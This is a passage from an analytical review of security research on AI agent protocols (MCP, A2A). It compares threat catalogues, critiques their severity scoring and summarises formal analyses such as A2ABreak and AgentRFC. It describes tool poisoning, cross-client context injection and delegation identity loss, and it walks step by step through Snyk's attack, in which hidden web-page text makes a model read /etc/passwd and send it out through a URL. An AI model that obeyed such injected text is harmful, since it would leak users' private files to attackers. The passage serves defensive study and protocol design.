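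Huang and colleagues have four entries for attacks of this kind: tool poisoning under data stores and tools, full schema poisoning under the server, and both "advanced tool poisoning" and preference manipulation under the model. The scores range from 46.5 out of 50 for tool poisoning to 10 for preference manipulation.

In all these cases, text that the converter's author controls enters the model's context and changes what the model does. Whether that counts as two, three or four threats depends on how finely the researchers divide it. Fine divisions help when the variants need different checks. For instance, a scanner that reads only the main description would miss an instruction in an input field. But a catalogue with 57 entries doesn't necessarily cover a wider range of attacks than one with 34.

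The same name can also refer to different attacks. Anbiaee and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean giving a tool a misleading name or description so that the client chooses it over the proper one. The converter's attack doesn't require the client to confuse one tool with another.

Threat catalogues can differ even when they use standard labels. Huang and colleagues file prompt injection under tampering in STRIDE, while Shen and colleagues file it under information disclosure. Both papers also refer to the top-ten list of language-model risks from the security foundation OWASP, but they use different editions, so LLM05 means supply-chain vulnerabilities in Huang and colleagues' paper and improper output handling in Shen and colleagues'.

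### Where the catalogues agree

The table compares five catalogues on eleven threats. Where a catalogue numbers its entries, the table gives the number of the matching entry. A dash means the catalogue has no matching entry. The last column shows how the protocols' own documents treat the threat.

| Threat | Coalition for Secure AI | Shen and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Rostamzadeh and colleagues | Anbiaee and colleagues | Protocol documents |
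|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in tool metadata | 2, 3 | 10, 11 | 22, 37, 48 | Tool poisoning | Tool poisoning, in a different sense | MCP: MUST for annotations, advice for descriptions |
| Instructions in data or tool results | 4, 11 | 12, 20 | 11, 49 | Prompt injection | – | MCP: MUST for servers, SHOULD for clients; A2A: advice |
| Lookalike tools or servers | 5 | 13, 14 | 8, 42 | Tool shadowing | Naming collision | MCP: indirectly |
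| Tool that changes after approval | 32, in part | 16 | 36 | Rug pull | Rug pull | – |
| Confused deputy | 8 | 4 | 34 | – | – | MCP: MUST |
| Stolen or replayed credentials | 16, 17, 19 | 2, 3 | 40, 53, 55 | Token theft | No limit on token lifetime | MCP: MUST |
| Overly broad permissions | 20 | 5 | 51 | Privilege escalation | Coarse token scope | MCP: advice |
| Malicious packages or installers | 25 | 26 | 15 | Malicious tool installation | Installer spoofing | MCP: MUST for one-click installation |
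| Exhausted resources | 14, 33 | 33 | 26, 47 | Resource overload | Missing rate limits | MCP: MUST for servers |
| Approval fatigue | 13 | 23 | – | – | – | – |
| Missing logs | 15, 34 | 38 | 30 | – | – | MCP: SHOULD |

Six of the eleven threats appear in all five catalogues, if the coalition's broader entry on update attacks counts as covering rug pulls. A seventh, instructions in tool metadata, appears in all five only if Anbiaee and colleagues' different use of "tool poisoning" counts. The seven include ordinary security problems, such as stolen credentials and exhausted resources, and threats that matter more when a language model chooses the tools.

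The most surprising gap is that neither Anbiaee and colleagues' twelve risks nor their longer list of reported threats includes prompt injection in ordinary data, such as the supplier's note in the invoice. A company that used only their list would overlook one of the best-known attacks on agents. The omission may be because they look for missing safeguards in protocols, and no message format can stop a model from obeying a note.

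The protocol documents don't list rug pulls or approval fatigue. Both weaken user consent, which MCP's security principles depend on. Approval fatigue sets in when users get so many approval requests that they stop reading them. Huang and colleagues don't list it as a separate threat, but they assume it when they describe their attacker.

The catalogues agree less about who should act. Rostamzadeh and colleagues make the registry the primary defense against tool poisoning, since it can reject a poisoned description before anyone installs the tool. Huang and colleagues want the client to check descriptions, restrict what tools can reach and show users the full inputs. The client's checks cover more servers, because users can add a server without going through a registry. A registry's checks protect many users at once, including those with clients that check poorly, so there is a good case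 for both.

There is much less to compare for A2A. Habler et al. and Anbiaee et al. both warn about false Agent Cards, which A2A 1.0 addresses only with optional signatures.

### How much of the agreement comes from shared sources

Many of the entries in the five teams' lists come from the same earlier publications, so the teams' agreement is weaker evidence that the lists are sound than it would be if they had found the threats independently.

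Shen and colleagues began with a fresh look at the protocol, but they credit each of their 38 threats to at least one earlier source. They cite Hou and colleagues for seven threats, MCP Security Bench (a collection of test attacks) for nine, and MCP's own security guidance for three. Their list therefore matches the maintainers' list partly because they copied from it.

Anbiaee and colleagues took their list of reported threats from 24 earlier works, including those of Hou, Gaire, Shen, Huang and their colleagues. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also worked from published attacks. Their sources include *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit with 31 types of attack in four categories. The Rostamzadeh and Shen papers cite it as MCPLib.

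Huang and colleagues took many of their host, client and server threats from Narajala and Habler's *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* and others from a list of the "Top 25" MCP vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues also use that list and credit it to the security company Adversa AI. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI helped lead the coalition's work on MCP.

The coalition's list and Shen and colleagues' list are especially close. More than twenty threat names match or nearly match, including unusual pairings such as "Excessive Permissions/Overexposure" and "File System Exposure/Path Traversal". Shen and colleagues don't cite the coalition's paper, which came out two months before theirs. Two teams are unlikely to have chosen so many of the same labels by chance, so the lists probably have a common source.

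Errors can spread in the same way. Anbiaee and colleagues write that MCP formally specifies the creation, operation and update phases, but those phases come from Hou and colleagues. According to Shen and colleagues, the life cycle in the MCP specification is that of a connection, from initialization to shutdown.

The number of catalogues that list a threat is weak evidence of its importance, because new compilations often repeat old ones. Studies that derive threats directly from a specification, as Lotfi and colleagues do for A2A, offer more independent support. A threat repeated from a shared source can still be real. The MCP maintainers, for example, describe the confused-deputy attack in detail.

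### What the severity scores rest on

Huang and colleagues score threats with DREAD, a method from Microsoft that rates five things:

- Damage: how much harm a successful attack does
- Reproducibility: how easily an attacker can repeat it
- Exploitability: how little skill or equipment it takes
- Affected users: how many people it harms
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find the weakness

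Each threat gets five ratings of up to 10, and their sum puts it in one of four bands: low (up to 10), medium (11 to 24), high (25 to 39) or critical (40 to 50). Tool poisoning gets 10 for damage, 7.5 for reproducibility, 9 for exploitability, 10 for affected users and 10 for discoverability, for a total of 46.5, which is critical.

The method is too imprecise to justify scores with decimals. The authors scored the host threats from their own understanding. For the client, the model and the data stores, they followed the severity ranking in the Top 25 list. For the server, they combined that list with what they learned from their own tests. Most of the scores are therefore expert opinion, much of it from one company's ranking.

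The scale also affects the ranking because it gives 5 points for damage when an attack discloses information and 10 when it makes a system unavailable. This helps explain why data exfiltration scores only 25, while denial of service against a server scores 42.5. A company with confidential invoices might consider a leak worse than a day without service.

Huang and colleagues chose tool poisoning for their experiments partly because they consider it the highest-risk attack, but their own tables show higher scores for prompt injection (50) and command injection (47.5). They also say that tool poisoning ranks first on OWASP's list, but the first entry is prompt injection in general.

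The score of 15 for data exposure between customers of a shared server fits poorly with a known incident. It reflects a reproducibility of zero and harm only to individual users, but the Coalition for Secure AI reports that a flaw of this type at the software company Asana affected up to 1,000 enterprises in May 2025.

Anbiaee and colleagues use a simpler scale, based on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They rate the likelihood (L) and impact (I) of each risk as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) and multiply the two:

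R = L × I

A risk is low if its likelihood and impact ratings multiply to 1 or 2, medium at 3 or 4, and high at 6 or 9. Small differences of opinion can change the result. A risk with medium likelihood and medium impact scores 4, but raising either rating by one step gives 6 and makes the risk high. Rating twelve risks for each of four protocols produces 48 results, which require 96 judgments because each combines two ratings.

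The researchers say they used no incident data. They estimated likelihood from whether each protocol requires a safeguard, makes it optional or omits it, and from how exposed a typical deployment is. They estimated impact from how far the damage could spread. This is a reasonable way to assess a new design. They generally rate MCP and Agora as the riskiest, with A2A in the middle. ANP tends to be rated safest because it ties each agent's identity to a cryptographic key.

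Such ratings depend on an accurate reading of the protocols, and some of the reasons given for them are doubtful. One MCP rating is based on the assumption that agents share their whole context with tools, although under MCP's design principles a server should not see the whole conversation. One A2A rating is based on Agent Cards being unsigned, although version 1.0 allows signatures. ANP's good results also reflect what its design is meant to do, and Zheng and Zhang still treat that protocol as a white paper.

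The two sets of ratings sometimes conflict. Anbiaee and colleagues expect excessive requests to an MCP server to do only local damage because a sandbox contains it. Huang and colleagues rate denial of service against a server as critical, with maximum damage and every user affected. MCP's guidance recommends a sandbox for local servers but doesn't require one, so the risk depends partly on how each operator sets up the server.

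## Attacks possible when everyone follows the A2A specification

The threat catalogues list ways to attack A2A but seldom establish whether the cause is the specification or the software built from it. In A2ABreak, published in September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues report eleven weaknesses in A2A 1.0.0 that remain when every agent follows the specification. They want the maintainers to change the specification.

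Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) had already evaluated A2A systems and described six attacks in *A2ASecBench*, so A2ABreak's claim to be the first systematic security analysis of A2A is too broad. A2ABreak adds a way to derive weaknesses from the specification itself, by turning its clauses into a formal model and searching that model for attacks.

### The full-compliance test

A finding in A2ABreak needs three things:

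- a sequence of steps that the specification allows
- a security goal that the specification states and that these steps defeat
- a missing rule that would have prevented them

An attack counts here only if it works when everyone, including the attacker, follows the whole A2A specification, including its recommendations and optional safeguards. It must also work entirely through A2A's own operations, so stealing a password by email doesn't count.

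These conditions exclude many familiar problems, such as an altered card that its publisher never signed or a task that a firm releases without an access check. If a finding meets the conditions, nobody can dismiss it by saying the victim should have turned on more protection.

Another of the paper's rules makes it easier for a gap to count as a finding. Lotfi and colleagues exclude gaps that A2A's designers left on purpose, but they don't accept "vague delegation" to implementers as a deliberate choice. They also count a clause as a gap if it requires an outcome without supplying a mechanism. A2A delegates a great deal. For instance, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that authorization boundaries are "not prescribed by the protocol". Readers who consider such delegation a legitimate design choice will accept fewer of the eleven findings, even if they agree with the rest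 of the analysis.

### From 929 statements to eleven findings

A2ABreak models A2A as a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another (transitions). For example, a task makes one transition when it goes from submitted to working.

Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, did most of the reading of the specification and most of the model building. They went through the text twice, once for definitions and once for sentences with a normative keyword such as MUST. Merging the results and checking each one against the source left 929 statements, of which only 283 described states or transitions. Most of the others specified which fields a message must or may contain.

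The pipeline then built a separate state machine for each of six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, task execution, interruption and termination. It connected the six machines and merged duplicates, which reduced 245 transitions to 76. The final model has 37 states. Human reviewers checked the output between the main steps so that an early misreading wouldn't affect later steps.

Next, the pipeline searched the state machine for possible weaknesses, such as a sensitive step with no permission check or a state that an agent could reach without completing an earlier one. Five searches produced 17 candidates. An automated review replayed the attack for each candidate, with everyone following the specification, and looked for a clause that would stop it. It rejected one candidate and accepted 16. The paper's first three authors then reviewed the 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found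 one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack.

One complete run of the analysis cost $40.97 in model fees, while an earlier analysis of cellular protocols that Lotfi and colleagues cite took about 2,800 hours of expert work. A2A's maintainers could therefore afford to repeat the analysis for every draft of the specification, although people would still have to review the results.

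To test how well the pipeline builds state machines, the researchers ran it on 14 other protocols that already had human-validated state machines. It recovered 104 of 108 states and 210 of 297 transitions (71%), with a language model judging whether differently worded labels meant the same thing. If the A2A state machine also lacks some transitions, the search could miss attacks that depend on them.

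### What the accuracy figures measure

Lotfi and colleagues report 73.3% precision and an F1 score of 84.6%. Precision is the share of reported weaknesses that turn out to be real. Leaving out the duplicate, the automated review had accepted 15 candidates, and the authors confirmed eleven:

11 / 15 = 73.3%

F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all real weaknesses that the method finds:

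F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A2ABreak's precision of 73.3% and F1 of 84.6% imply a recall of 100%. That recall counts only the weaknesses among the pipeline's own candidates, none of which the automated review wrongly rejected. It doesn't show that A2ABreak found every flaw in A2A, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with. If A2A had eleven further flaws that none of the searches proposed, recall would be 50% and F1 about 59%.

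The precision figure also depends on the test designers' judgment. With only 15 candidates, changing the verdict on one would move the figure by almost seven percentage points.

As a baseline, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification and the same rules, but no state machine. Two runs produced nine candidate attacks, all of which failed review, mostly because the model had overlooked a clause that already prevented the attack. This is good evidence that one model reading the text unaided was unreliable at this task, but weaker evidence that the state machine made the difference, because A2ABreak also ran more searches and people corrected its intermediate results.

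### The eleven findings

Lotfi and colleagues explain three of the findings in detail: context injection, identity loss and skill claims. For the other eight, they give only a name, a threat category and the relevant clauses. The descriptions of those eight below are interpretations of the names and clauses.

| Stage | Finding | What the specification leaves open | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|---|
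| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | Nobody verifies the skills on an Agent Card | Spoofing |
| Discovery | Signing-key trust gap | A card can point to the key that verifies its own signature | Spoofing |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | A context has no owner | Information disclosure, tampering |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | An open stream of updates may continue after a client loses access | Information disclosure |
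| Task execution | Artifact chunk integrity gap | A client can't verify a result that arrives in pieces | Tampering |
| Task execution | Concurrent access | The situation may change between a permission check and the action that relies on it | Tampering, elevation of privilege |
| Task execution | Unverified webhook address | A client needn't prove that it controls the address | Denial of service, information disclosure |
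| Interruption | Authorization scope amplification | Nothing limits a request for authorization to what the task needs | Elevation of privilege |
| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | An agent can't tell who started a chain of tasks | Spoofing, information disclosure |
| Interruption | Circular delegation deadlock | Agents may delegate in a circle and wait for one another | Denial of service |
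| Interruption | No timeout for interrupted tasks | A paused task may wait forever | Denial of service |

Some of these attacks are better examples than others of what is possible when everyone follows the specification. Agents that follow every recommendation refuse webhooks on private networks, so the webhook finding presumably concerns public addresses. For example, a client could direct a stream of notifications at someone else's website.

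The signing-key finding is harder to reconcile with the test. Under the specification, clients MAY keep a store of trusted keys for providers they know, and the test assumes every optional safeguard is in use. The weakness should therefore affect only agents whose providers aren't in the store.

The test also requires each attack to defeat a stated security goal, but the paper's list of findings doesn't identify those goals. This omission matters most for circular delegation and missing timeouts. Both could leave a company with tasks that never finish, but the specification's security section contains no guarantee that every task will end.

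### Entry into another client's context

This weakness could let a rival obtain the manufacturer's supplier file from the compliance firm's agent. The rival's messages would also enter the manufacturer's stored history, where they could distort the manufacturer's later results. The rival must first learn the identifier, perhaps from a log file.

Under the A2A specification, a client may start a new task in an existing context by supplying only the context identifier. The specification recommends that agents treat everything under one identifier as the same conversation and use it to give relevant answers. An agent must reject a message if its task belongs to a different context, but a new task doesn't belong to any context yet, so this check doesn't apply. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the mandatory authorization rules cover only operations on tasks, not contexts.

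The A2A specification applies its access limits to all operations that access or list "tasks and other resources". A stored conversation could reasonably count as a resource, in which case the firm's agent would be at fault rather than the specification.

But the detailed rules that follow cover only task operations, and each agent's developer sets the access boundaries. A careful developer could read the whole section and still protect only tasks. Zheng and Zhang's label for unclear requirements, "Ambiguity-Fail", therefore fits this finding better than the claim that A2A has no rule.

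Lotfi and colleagues propose that the remote agent record who created each context. The agent would have to reject messages from anyone except the owner and authorized participants, and it couldn't use the stored history to answer them. This would settle the ambiguity, and colleagues or partner companies could still share a context if the owner approved.

### Loss of identity across delegation

A2A authenticates each agent only to the next one in a chain, which causes particular trouble when a task pauses for authorization. Suppose the sanctions agent, working for the compliance firm's agent, pauses its task to request authorization to access a restricted database. The compliance firm's agent can then pause its own task and pass the request back to the purchasing agent, which shows it to an employee.

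The employee sees a request that appears to come from the purchasing agent. A2A requires a message explaining what authorization the task needs, but the protocol has no standard field for the agent that first asked, the number of agents in between or the person they are working for. A dishonest agent in the middle could write a misleading explanation. The service that issues the credential doesn't receive those three details through A2A either, so it can't make an informed decision.

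Lotfi and colleagues also warn that an agent in the middle could keep a credential that passes through it and reuse it later. This part of the finding is less certain because the full-compliance test assumes that everyone follows the specification's recommendations on credentials. Agents must arrange to receive credentials outside A2A unless the parties have agreed on another method, and the specification recommends a secure channel that delivers them directly to the agent that needs them. If credentials do travel through the chain, the specification recommends binding each one to the requesting agent and encrypting it so that no other agent can read it.

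The researchers answer that nobody can bind a credential to an agent that the protocol doesn't identify. This argument is strong for companies with no prior relationship, but weaker where the parties have negotiated their own way of passing credentials, because they could include the agent's identity in that arrangement. The uncertainty about who is asking follows directly from the specification, while the theft depends on how the credential is sent.

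The proposed fix is a signed token that identifies the original requester and every agent in the chain. The existing OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard could provide it. When a task pauses to request authorization, the request would have to include this information. The credential would work only at the intended service and only for an agent that holds a particular private key, so an intermediary agent could not use a copy.

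### Skill claims and signed Agent Cards

An agent's operator writes the skill descriptions on its Agent Card, and client agents rely on them when choosing where to send work. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes a host agent that assesses the available agents and submits the task to the one that seems most qualified. A dishonest operator could advertise sanctions screening that its agent can't perform. The operator would then receive the manufacturer's confidential file, keep a copy and return an invented report. Lotfi and colleagues found no A2A rule that this would violate.

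A signature on the card doesn't solve the problem. The operator converts the card to a standard format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and signs the result with a private key. The client converts the card it received in the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. A successful check shows only that the holder of the private key signed a card with exactly this content.

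A valid signature shows that the compliance firm published the card only if the client got the firm's public key from a source it already trusts. The signature may include a web address for the key, so an impostor could create a false card, sign it with a new key and supply that key's address, and the signature would be valid. Ghumare likewise writes in the second part of his developer guide that signing protects a card's integrity, but the client must separately decide whether to trust the organization behind the key.

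A valid signature on an Agent Card doesn't show that the agent has the skills the card lists. The signature also covers only the card's text, so the operator could replace the agent's model or tools the next day without invalidating it.

Lotfi and colleagues suggest that independent assessors sign statements about individual skills. Each statement would link a skill to a particular agent and signing key for a limited period. Before delegating a sensitive task, a client would have to verify the statement with an assessor's key from its own trusted list and couldn't rely on a key address in the agent's card.

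Before this proposal could work, assessors would have to agree on what to test. According to Ghumare, A2A doesn't define what any skill means, because a skill consists only of names, tags and examples. One company's "sanctions screening" might cover a single government list, while another's might cover dozens. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't certify what an agent does while it runs, so an approved agent could still copy the supplier file.

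Of the three findings they explain in detail, the one on skill claims fits their own test least well. Card signing is meant to show that a card is unaltered and comes from the claimed provider, and it can do both if the client has the right key. The specification includes no comparable guarantee that skill descriptions are true. False descriptions pose a real risk to clients, but that risk is harder to attribute to a broken security goal.

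### Formal checks of the three findings

The researchers also tested these three findings with model checkers, programs that search a simplified model for any sequence of steps that violates a chosen rule. They used Alloy for contexts and skill claims, and TLA+ for delegation. Each model included A2A's existing protections, but the checkers still found a violation. Adding the proposed repair removed it.

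These checks support the logic of the repairs, but they can't show that the models represent the specification correctly. If the model of contexts applies authorization checks only to tasks, which is how the researchers read the specification, the violation follows from that reading. Someone who reads the specification as already protecting contexts would build a different model and might get a different result. The researchers leave formal checks of the other proposed repairs, and tests of all eleven findings on running A2A systems, for future work.

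### Token lifetimes and sensitive data

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, had criticized A2A more than a year earlier, with payments, identity documents and personal data in mind. They identify six weaknesses:

- A2A sets no strict limit on how long a token for a sensitive transaction remains valid.
- It doesn't require strong authentication, such as a fingerprint or a second factor, for high-value transactions.
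- Token permissions may be too broad.
- Users have no standard way to see and approve the sharing of their data.
- Agents may receive more data than they need.
- Even a well-meaning agent may leak data after a prompt injection.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to book a vacation. The agent gives a booking agent a payment token that works for hours or days, and it reads the user's entire calendar, including medical appointments. Under the paper's proposal, the user first approves sharing only the free dates and later approves specific amounts for the hotel, flight and taxi. The user's bank issues a token that covers those payments and expires after five minutes. The bank also asks the user to confirm by text message or fingerprint before it pays.

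They propose seven changes. Tokens for sensitive operations would last 30 seconds to five minutes and carry narrow permissions. The protocol would require strong authentication, include a field for consent and support compliance with payment regulations. Sensitive data would go directly from the user to the service provider where possible, and one approval could cover a series of related payments so users don't tire of confirming each one.

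Louck and colleagues ask what safeguards sensitive data needs, whereas Lotfi and colleagues ask whether an attack works despite the existing safeguards. A long-lived token would probably not count as a flaw under the A2ABreak test, because clients obtain tokens outside A2A and a theft would usually happen outside it too. The two teams agree more closely on remedies, since both want credentials that grant less access and are harder to reuse.

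The evidence in Louck and colleagues' paper is also less specific to A2A. To show the danger of weak token controls, they cite a flaw in the software platform GitLab, which kept accepting revoked tokens on some connections. For missing authentication, they cite the 2022 breach of the insurer Medibank, which exposed the data of 9.7 million people. These incidents show that the dangers are real, but not that A2A makes them more likely. The paper is also inconsistent about consent. Its overview says A2A messages carry consent fields by default, but it later proposes adding one.

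Very short token lifetimes can also be impractical, because A2A supports tasks that run for hours and pause for human input. A five-minute token could expire before the agent is ready to use it. The proposal works best if the agent requests the token just before the payment, as in the vacation example.

### The maintainers' position

A2A's maintainers could reply that each deployment should set its own access rules. One company may want each employee's tasks kept private, while another may want a whole team to share them. A single rule in the protocol could prevent one of these uses.

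A developer had raised the context problem months before A2ABreak appeared, and people working on the project gave much the same answer then. In March 2026, *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, by amit-raut, proposed a change to A2A's Python SDK that would have let developers record the first user of a context as its owner and reject everyone else. The weakness is more credible because two parties reported it, apparently independently.

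A contributor who reviewed the proposal replied that authorization for a context is "entirely up to the agent developer", and that the SDK couldn't impose one policy on everyone. In April, a project member added that the SDK tracks who owns a task because it stores tasks itself. It doesn't use context identifiers to store or fetch anything, but passes them with the caller's identity to the developer's own code, which can check whether the caller is authorized to use the context.

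The same project member had also corrected "a few bad patterns" in the project's sample code. Errors in official samples, which developers often copy, suggest that the specification's guidance on contexts isn't clear enough. Amit-raut accepted that the protocol deliberately leaves authorization to developers and offered to keep the ownership check as an option.

The Java SDK takes a similar approach to tasks. In June 2026, *feat!: add TaskAuthorizationProvider SPI for per-user task authorization* (kabir, 2026) added an optional component that checks which user may read or change a task. The component shipped in version 1.1.0 of the SDK (WildFly, *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!*, 2026). The specification requires access checks on tasks, but developers who use this SDK still have to supply the rules.

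A reviewer of the Java change noticed that two simultaneous requests for the same new task might both be checked before the task has a recorded owner. The reviewer considered this safe as long as developers follow the documented instructions for recording ownership. The problem, a gap between checking a permission and acting on it, resembles A2ABreak's finding on concurrent access.

Lotfi and colleagues sent the maintainers proposed fixes for context injection and identity loss, which they consider their two most severe findings. They say they are working with A2A's Technical Steering Committee on the specification, but they don't describe the committee's response. The committee includes representatives from Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM, according to DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol*.

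A later working draft of the specification, as quoted by AGNTCY, still leaves implementers to define what an authorization covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. The draft does forbid agents to treat a pause for authorization as permission in itself. AGNTCY considers the gap deliberate and suggests filling it with a separate authorization format that ties an agent's permission to one task, specific actions and a short lifetime. AGNTCY doesn't issue such authorizations yet. Lotfi and colleagues would also accept a standardized extension for carrying identity across a chain, so the two proposals are compatible.

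The case for leaving rules to deployments is strongest for contexts, because the compliance firm can protect the manufacturer's history on its own by checking who owns a context before using it. A clearer sentence in the specification would still help by informing every developer that the check is necessary.

The argument is much weaker for delegation. The sanctions agent can't learn that a request began with the manufacturer unless the compliance firm's agent passes that information on in a verifiable form. Companies that have never dealt with each other need a common format for this, whether in the core specification or in an extension that all of them adopt.

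## Failures that appear when protocols and servers are combined

A composition failure appears only when somebody connects servers or protocols that each work as specified. Delegation in A2A is close to an example, because every agent in a chain can follow the rules and the employee at the end still can't tell who is asking. Some researchers think such failures are the main unsolved problem in agent protocols and persist because nobody is responsible for interactions between components.

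Zheng and Zhang set out this view in AgentRFC in March 2026, holding back some results while they disclosed them to the affected projects. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed in June, with three more authors, more tests and a reworked tool called AgentThread. Both papers apply eleven similar checks to the same five protocols. They are two stages of one project, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

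### One hidden instruction and two servers

The June paper starts from an attack in Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025). Researchers at Snyk, a security company, connected the chat application LibreChat, running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to two MCP servers. Anthropic's official Fetch server retrieves web pages. A community server called markdownify-mcp converts web pages and local files into Markdown, a plain-text format. The attack runs as follows:

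1. The user asks the agent to fetch a web page that an attacker controls.
2. The Fetch server returns the page, including a paragraph that browsers don't display, and all of it enters the model's context.
3. The hidden paragraph tells the model to have the other server convert `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the accounts on a computer.
4. It also tells the model to add the result to the end of a web address on the attacker's machine and fetch that address. The request itself delivers the file.

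LibreChat didn't prompt the user to confirm any of this. Every message was valid MCP, and each server did the kind of work its developers built it for.

The example is less purely a composition failure than Zheng and colleagues suggest, because markdownify-mcp also had ordinary coding flaws. It would read any file its process could open and fetch any web address. Snyk supplied fixes for both flaws in May 2025, and the maintainer merged them. Limiting the server to one folder would have protected the account list, but not the files inside that folder, such as a bookkeeper's invoices. The exposure of those files is a true composition failure, because the user installed the server so that the agent could read them.

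### Who owns the missing rule

The system could stop the theft by enforcing a simple rule that text from the web must not cause the agent to read a local file and send it out. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no component, viewed alone, is responsible for enforcing this rule. The Fetch server handles network access but receives no information about where the text in a web address came from. The conversion server receives a request for a file but not the reason for it. The host selects the tools, and the user interface may handle consent. Audit logs have the same weakness, since each call looks normal on its own and only the sequence reveals the theft.

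MCP makes the host responsible in general terms. Both the November 2024 and July 2026 versions of its architecture page say that the host controls interactions between servers and enforces security boundaries. But these are design principles without a binding keyword such as "MUST", and they don't specify what a host has to block. The overview from Model Context Protocol (2025) is more specific and says that hosts must not send resource data elsewhere without the user's consent. However, that "must" is in lower case, and the file in Snyk's example came from a tool, which MCP treats separately from resources.

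The MCP specification can set rules for combinations of servers. Its July 2026 tools page recommends that clients distinguish identically named tools from different servers, for example with a prefix. A rule about data flow is harder to write, because the host must be able to identify which text is untrusted and which data is private. GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a proposal for labels that would mark both, according to the maintainers' March 2026 post on the MCP blog. An MCP list of proposals still showed it as a draft that spring.

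### From a clause to a replayed attack

To find such failures systematically, Zheng and colleagues first collect a protocol's documents and use software to help extract the clauses that affect behavior or security. For each clause, they record who must act, how binding the instruction is and where it appears. If a clause has two plausible readings, they mark it as ambiguous and try both in the later analysis.

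A compiler then turns the records into a state machine in TLA+, the language A2ABreak also used for its delegation check. In the Snyk example, the state would record whether untrusted text has entered the context, whether the agent has read a file and whether it has sent anything out. The model distinguishes steps the protocol allows, events such as a token expiring, and actions by an attacker, so a reader can see whether a failure requires an attacker.

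Next, a model checker called TLC tries the possible orders of steps, up to a limit of twelve operations. In every state it reaches, it tests an invariant, a statement that should always be true. If the invariant is false in some state, TLC returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to that state. The researchers check each invariant in a separate run because the search stops at the first failure.

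A counterexample in the model may not occur in real software, so the last stage replays its sequence on real SDKs and servers through adapters the researchers write by hand. Where there is nothing to run, they inspect the source code for a missing safeguard. This is weaker evidence, and the June paper labels it separately.

### A rule for delegated permissions

One of the invariants in AgentRFC limits what an agent may pass on. For any two different agents A and B:

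delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

The left side is the set of permissions A has delegated to B, and the right side is the set A originally held. The symbol ⊆ means that every permission in the first set is also in the second.

Suppose A is the compliance firm's agent, B is the sanctions agent, and A originally has permission only to read supplier files.

1. At the start, A has delegated nothing. The empty set is a subset of {read}, so the rule holds.
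2. A delegates reading to B. The rule still holds, because {read} is a subset of {read}.
3. An attacker who controls A makes it delegate payment as well. The left side is now {read, pay}, the right side is still {read}, and the rule fails.

A2A sets no limit on the scope of a delegation, so its specification doesn't forbid the third step. The delegation alone doesn't let the sanctions agent make payments, because a bank would still require a valid token and A has none to give. The attacker gains something only if a service or another agent accepts A's claim about what B may do.

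Read literally, the rule may also be too strict. Suppose the purchasing agent gives A access to an additional file during the task, and A passes that access to B with the manufacturer's approval. Nobody has gained more access than the manufacturer allowed, but this breaks the rule because A didn't have the permission originally. A rule for real deployments would have to count permissions that an agent legitimately received later.

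### What changed between March and June

| | Zheng and Zhang, March 2026 | Zheng and colleagues, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification-level findings | 33 | 35 |
| Implementation tests | 42 | 80 |
| Combinations modeled | 5 | 8 |
| Composition checks that failed | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |
| MCP version cited | 2024-11-05 | 2025-11-25 |

The number of specification-level findings barely changed between March and June, but some of the individual assessments changed. In the March analysis, ANP was rated the least mature protocol, with a minimal message format and vague rules for closing sessions. In June it passed the checks on both points, and the researchers credited it with the strongest built-in security mechanisms of the five protocols. The papers also expand the initials "ANP" differently, so they may have relied on different documents.

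A2A's result changed too. The March paper states that no protocol cryptographically binds a list of capabilities to the agent that declares it. In June, A2A passed the check for this binding, although its specification makes signing Agent Cards optional.

The drop in the failure rate for combinations, from 95% in March to 70% in June, doesn't show that the protocols became safer, because the June total includes twelve controls, such as a check that a bridge between protocols can't create a login from nothing. The other 31 checks look for attack paths. If all twelve controls passed, 30 of those 31 failed, which would be close to the March rate. The paper doesn't report how many failures were in each group.

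### How many findings break a MUST

The 35 findings in the June paper come from 55 checks, eleven on each of five protocols. Ten of the other checks passed, and ten didn't apply.

| Protocol | Findings | Of these, confirmed in software | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| A2A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| ANP | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 0 | 1 |
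| Total | 35 | 12 | 10 |

The column for software confirmation is uncertain because a second table in the same paper lists two of the ANP findings and all six for the Agent Client Protocol as software failures, except that it names a capability check in place of the session check. By that table's count, implementation tests support 19 of the 35 findings. The model checker found violations of only 24 single-protocol invariants, so some findings must rest on something else, presumably a reading of the documents or the composed models.

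The June paper again distinguishes between broken requirements, neglected recommendations and missing rules. It doesn't give totals for these classes but states the class of 16 findings. Two involve a MUST, both in MCP. Three involve recommendations in MCP, on consent, logging and credentials. The other eleven break rules that the researchers added: one in MCP, four in A2A and all six in the Agent Client Protocol. Broken requirements therefore make up less than half of the headline figure of 35.

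One of the two MUST findings concerns MCP sessions, and the researchers found that the HTTP transport compensates for that gap in practice. The other concerns the requirement that servers sanitize tool outputs. The SDK passed five planted instructions through unchanged, and MCP's official reference servers for web pages, SQLite databases and Git let through all eleven test injections.

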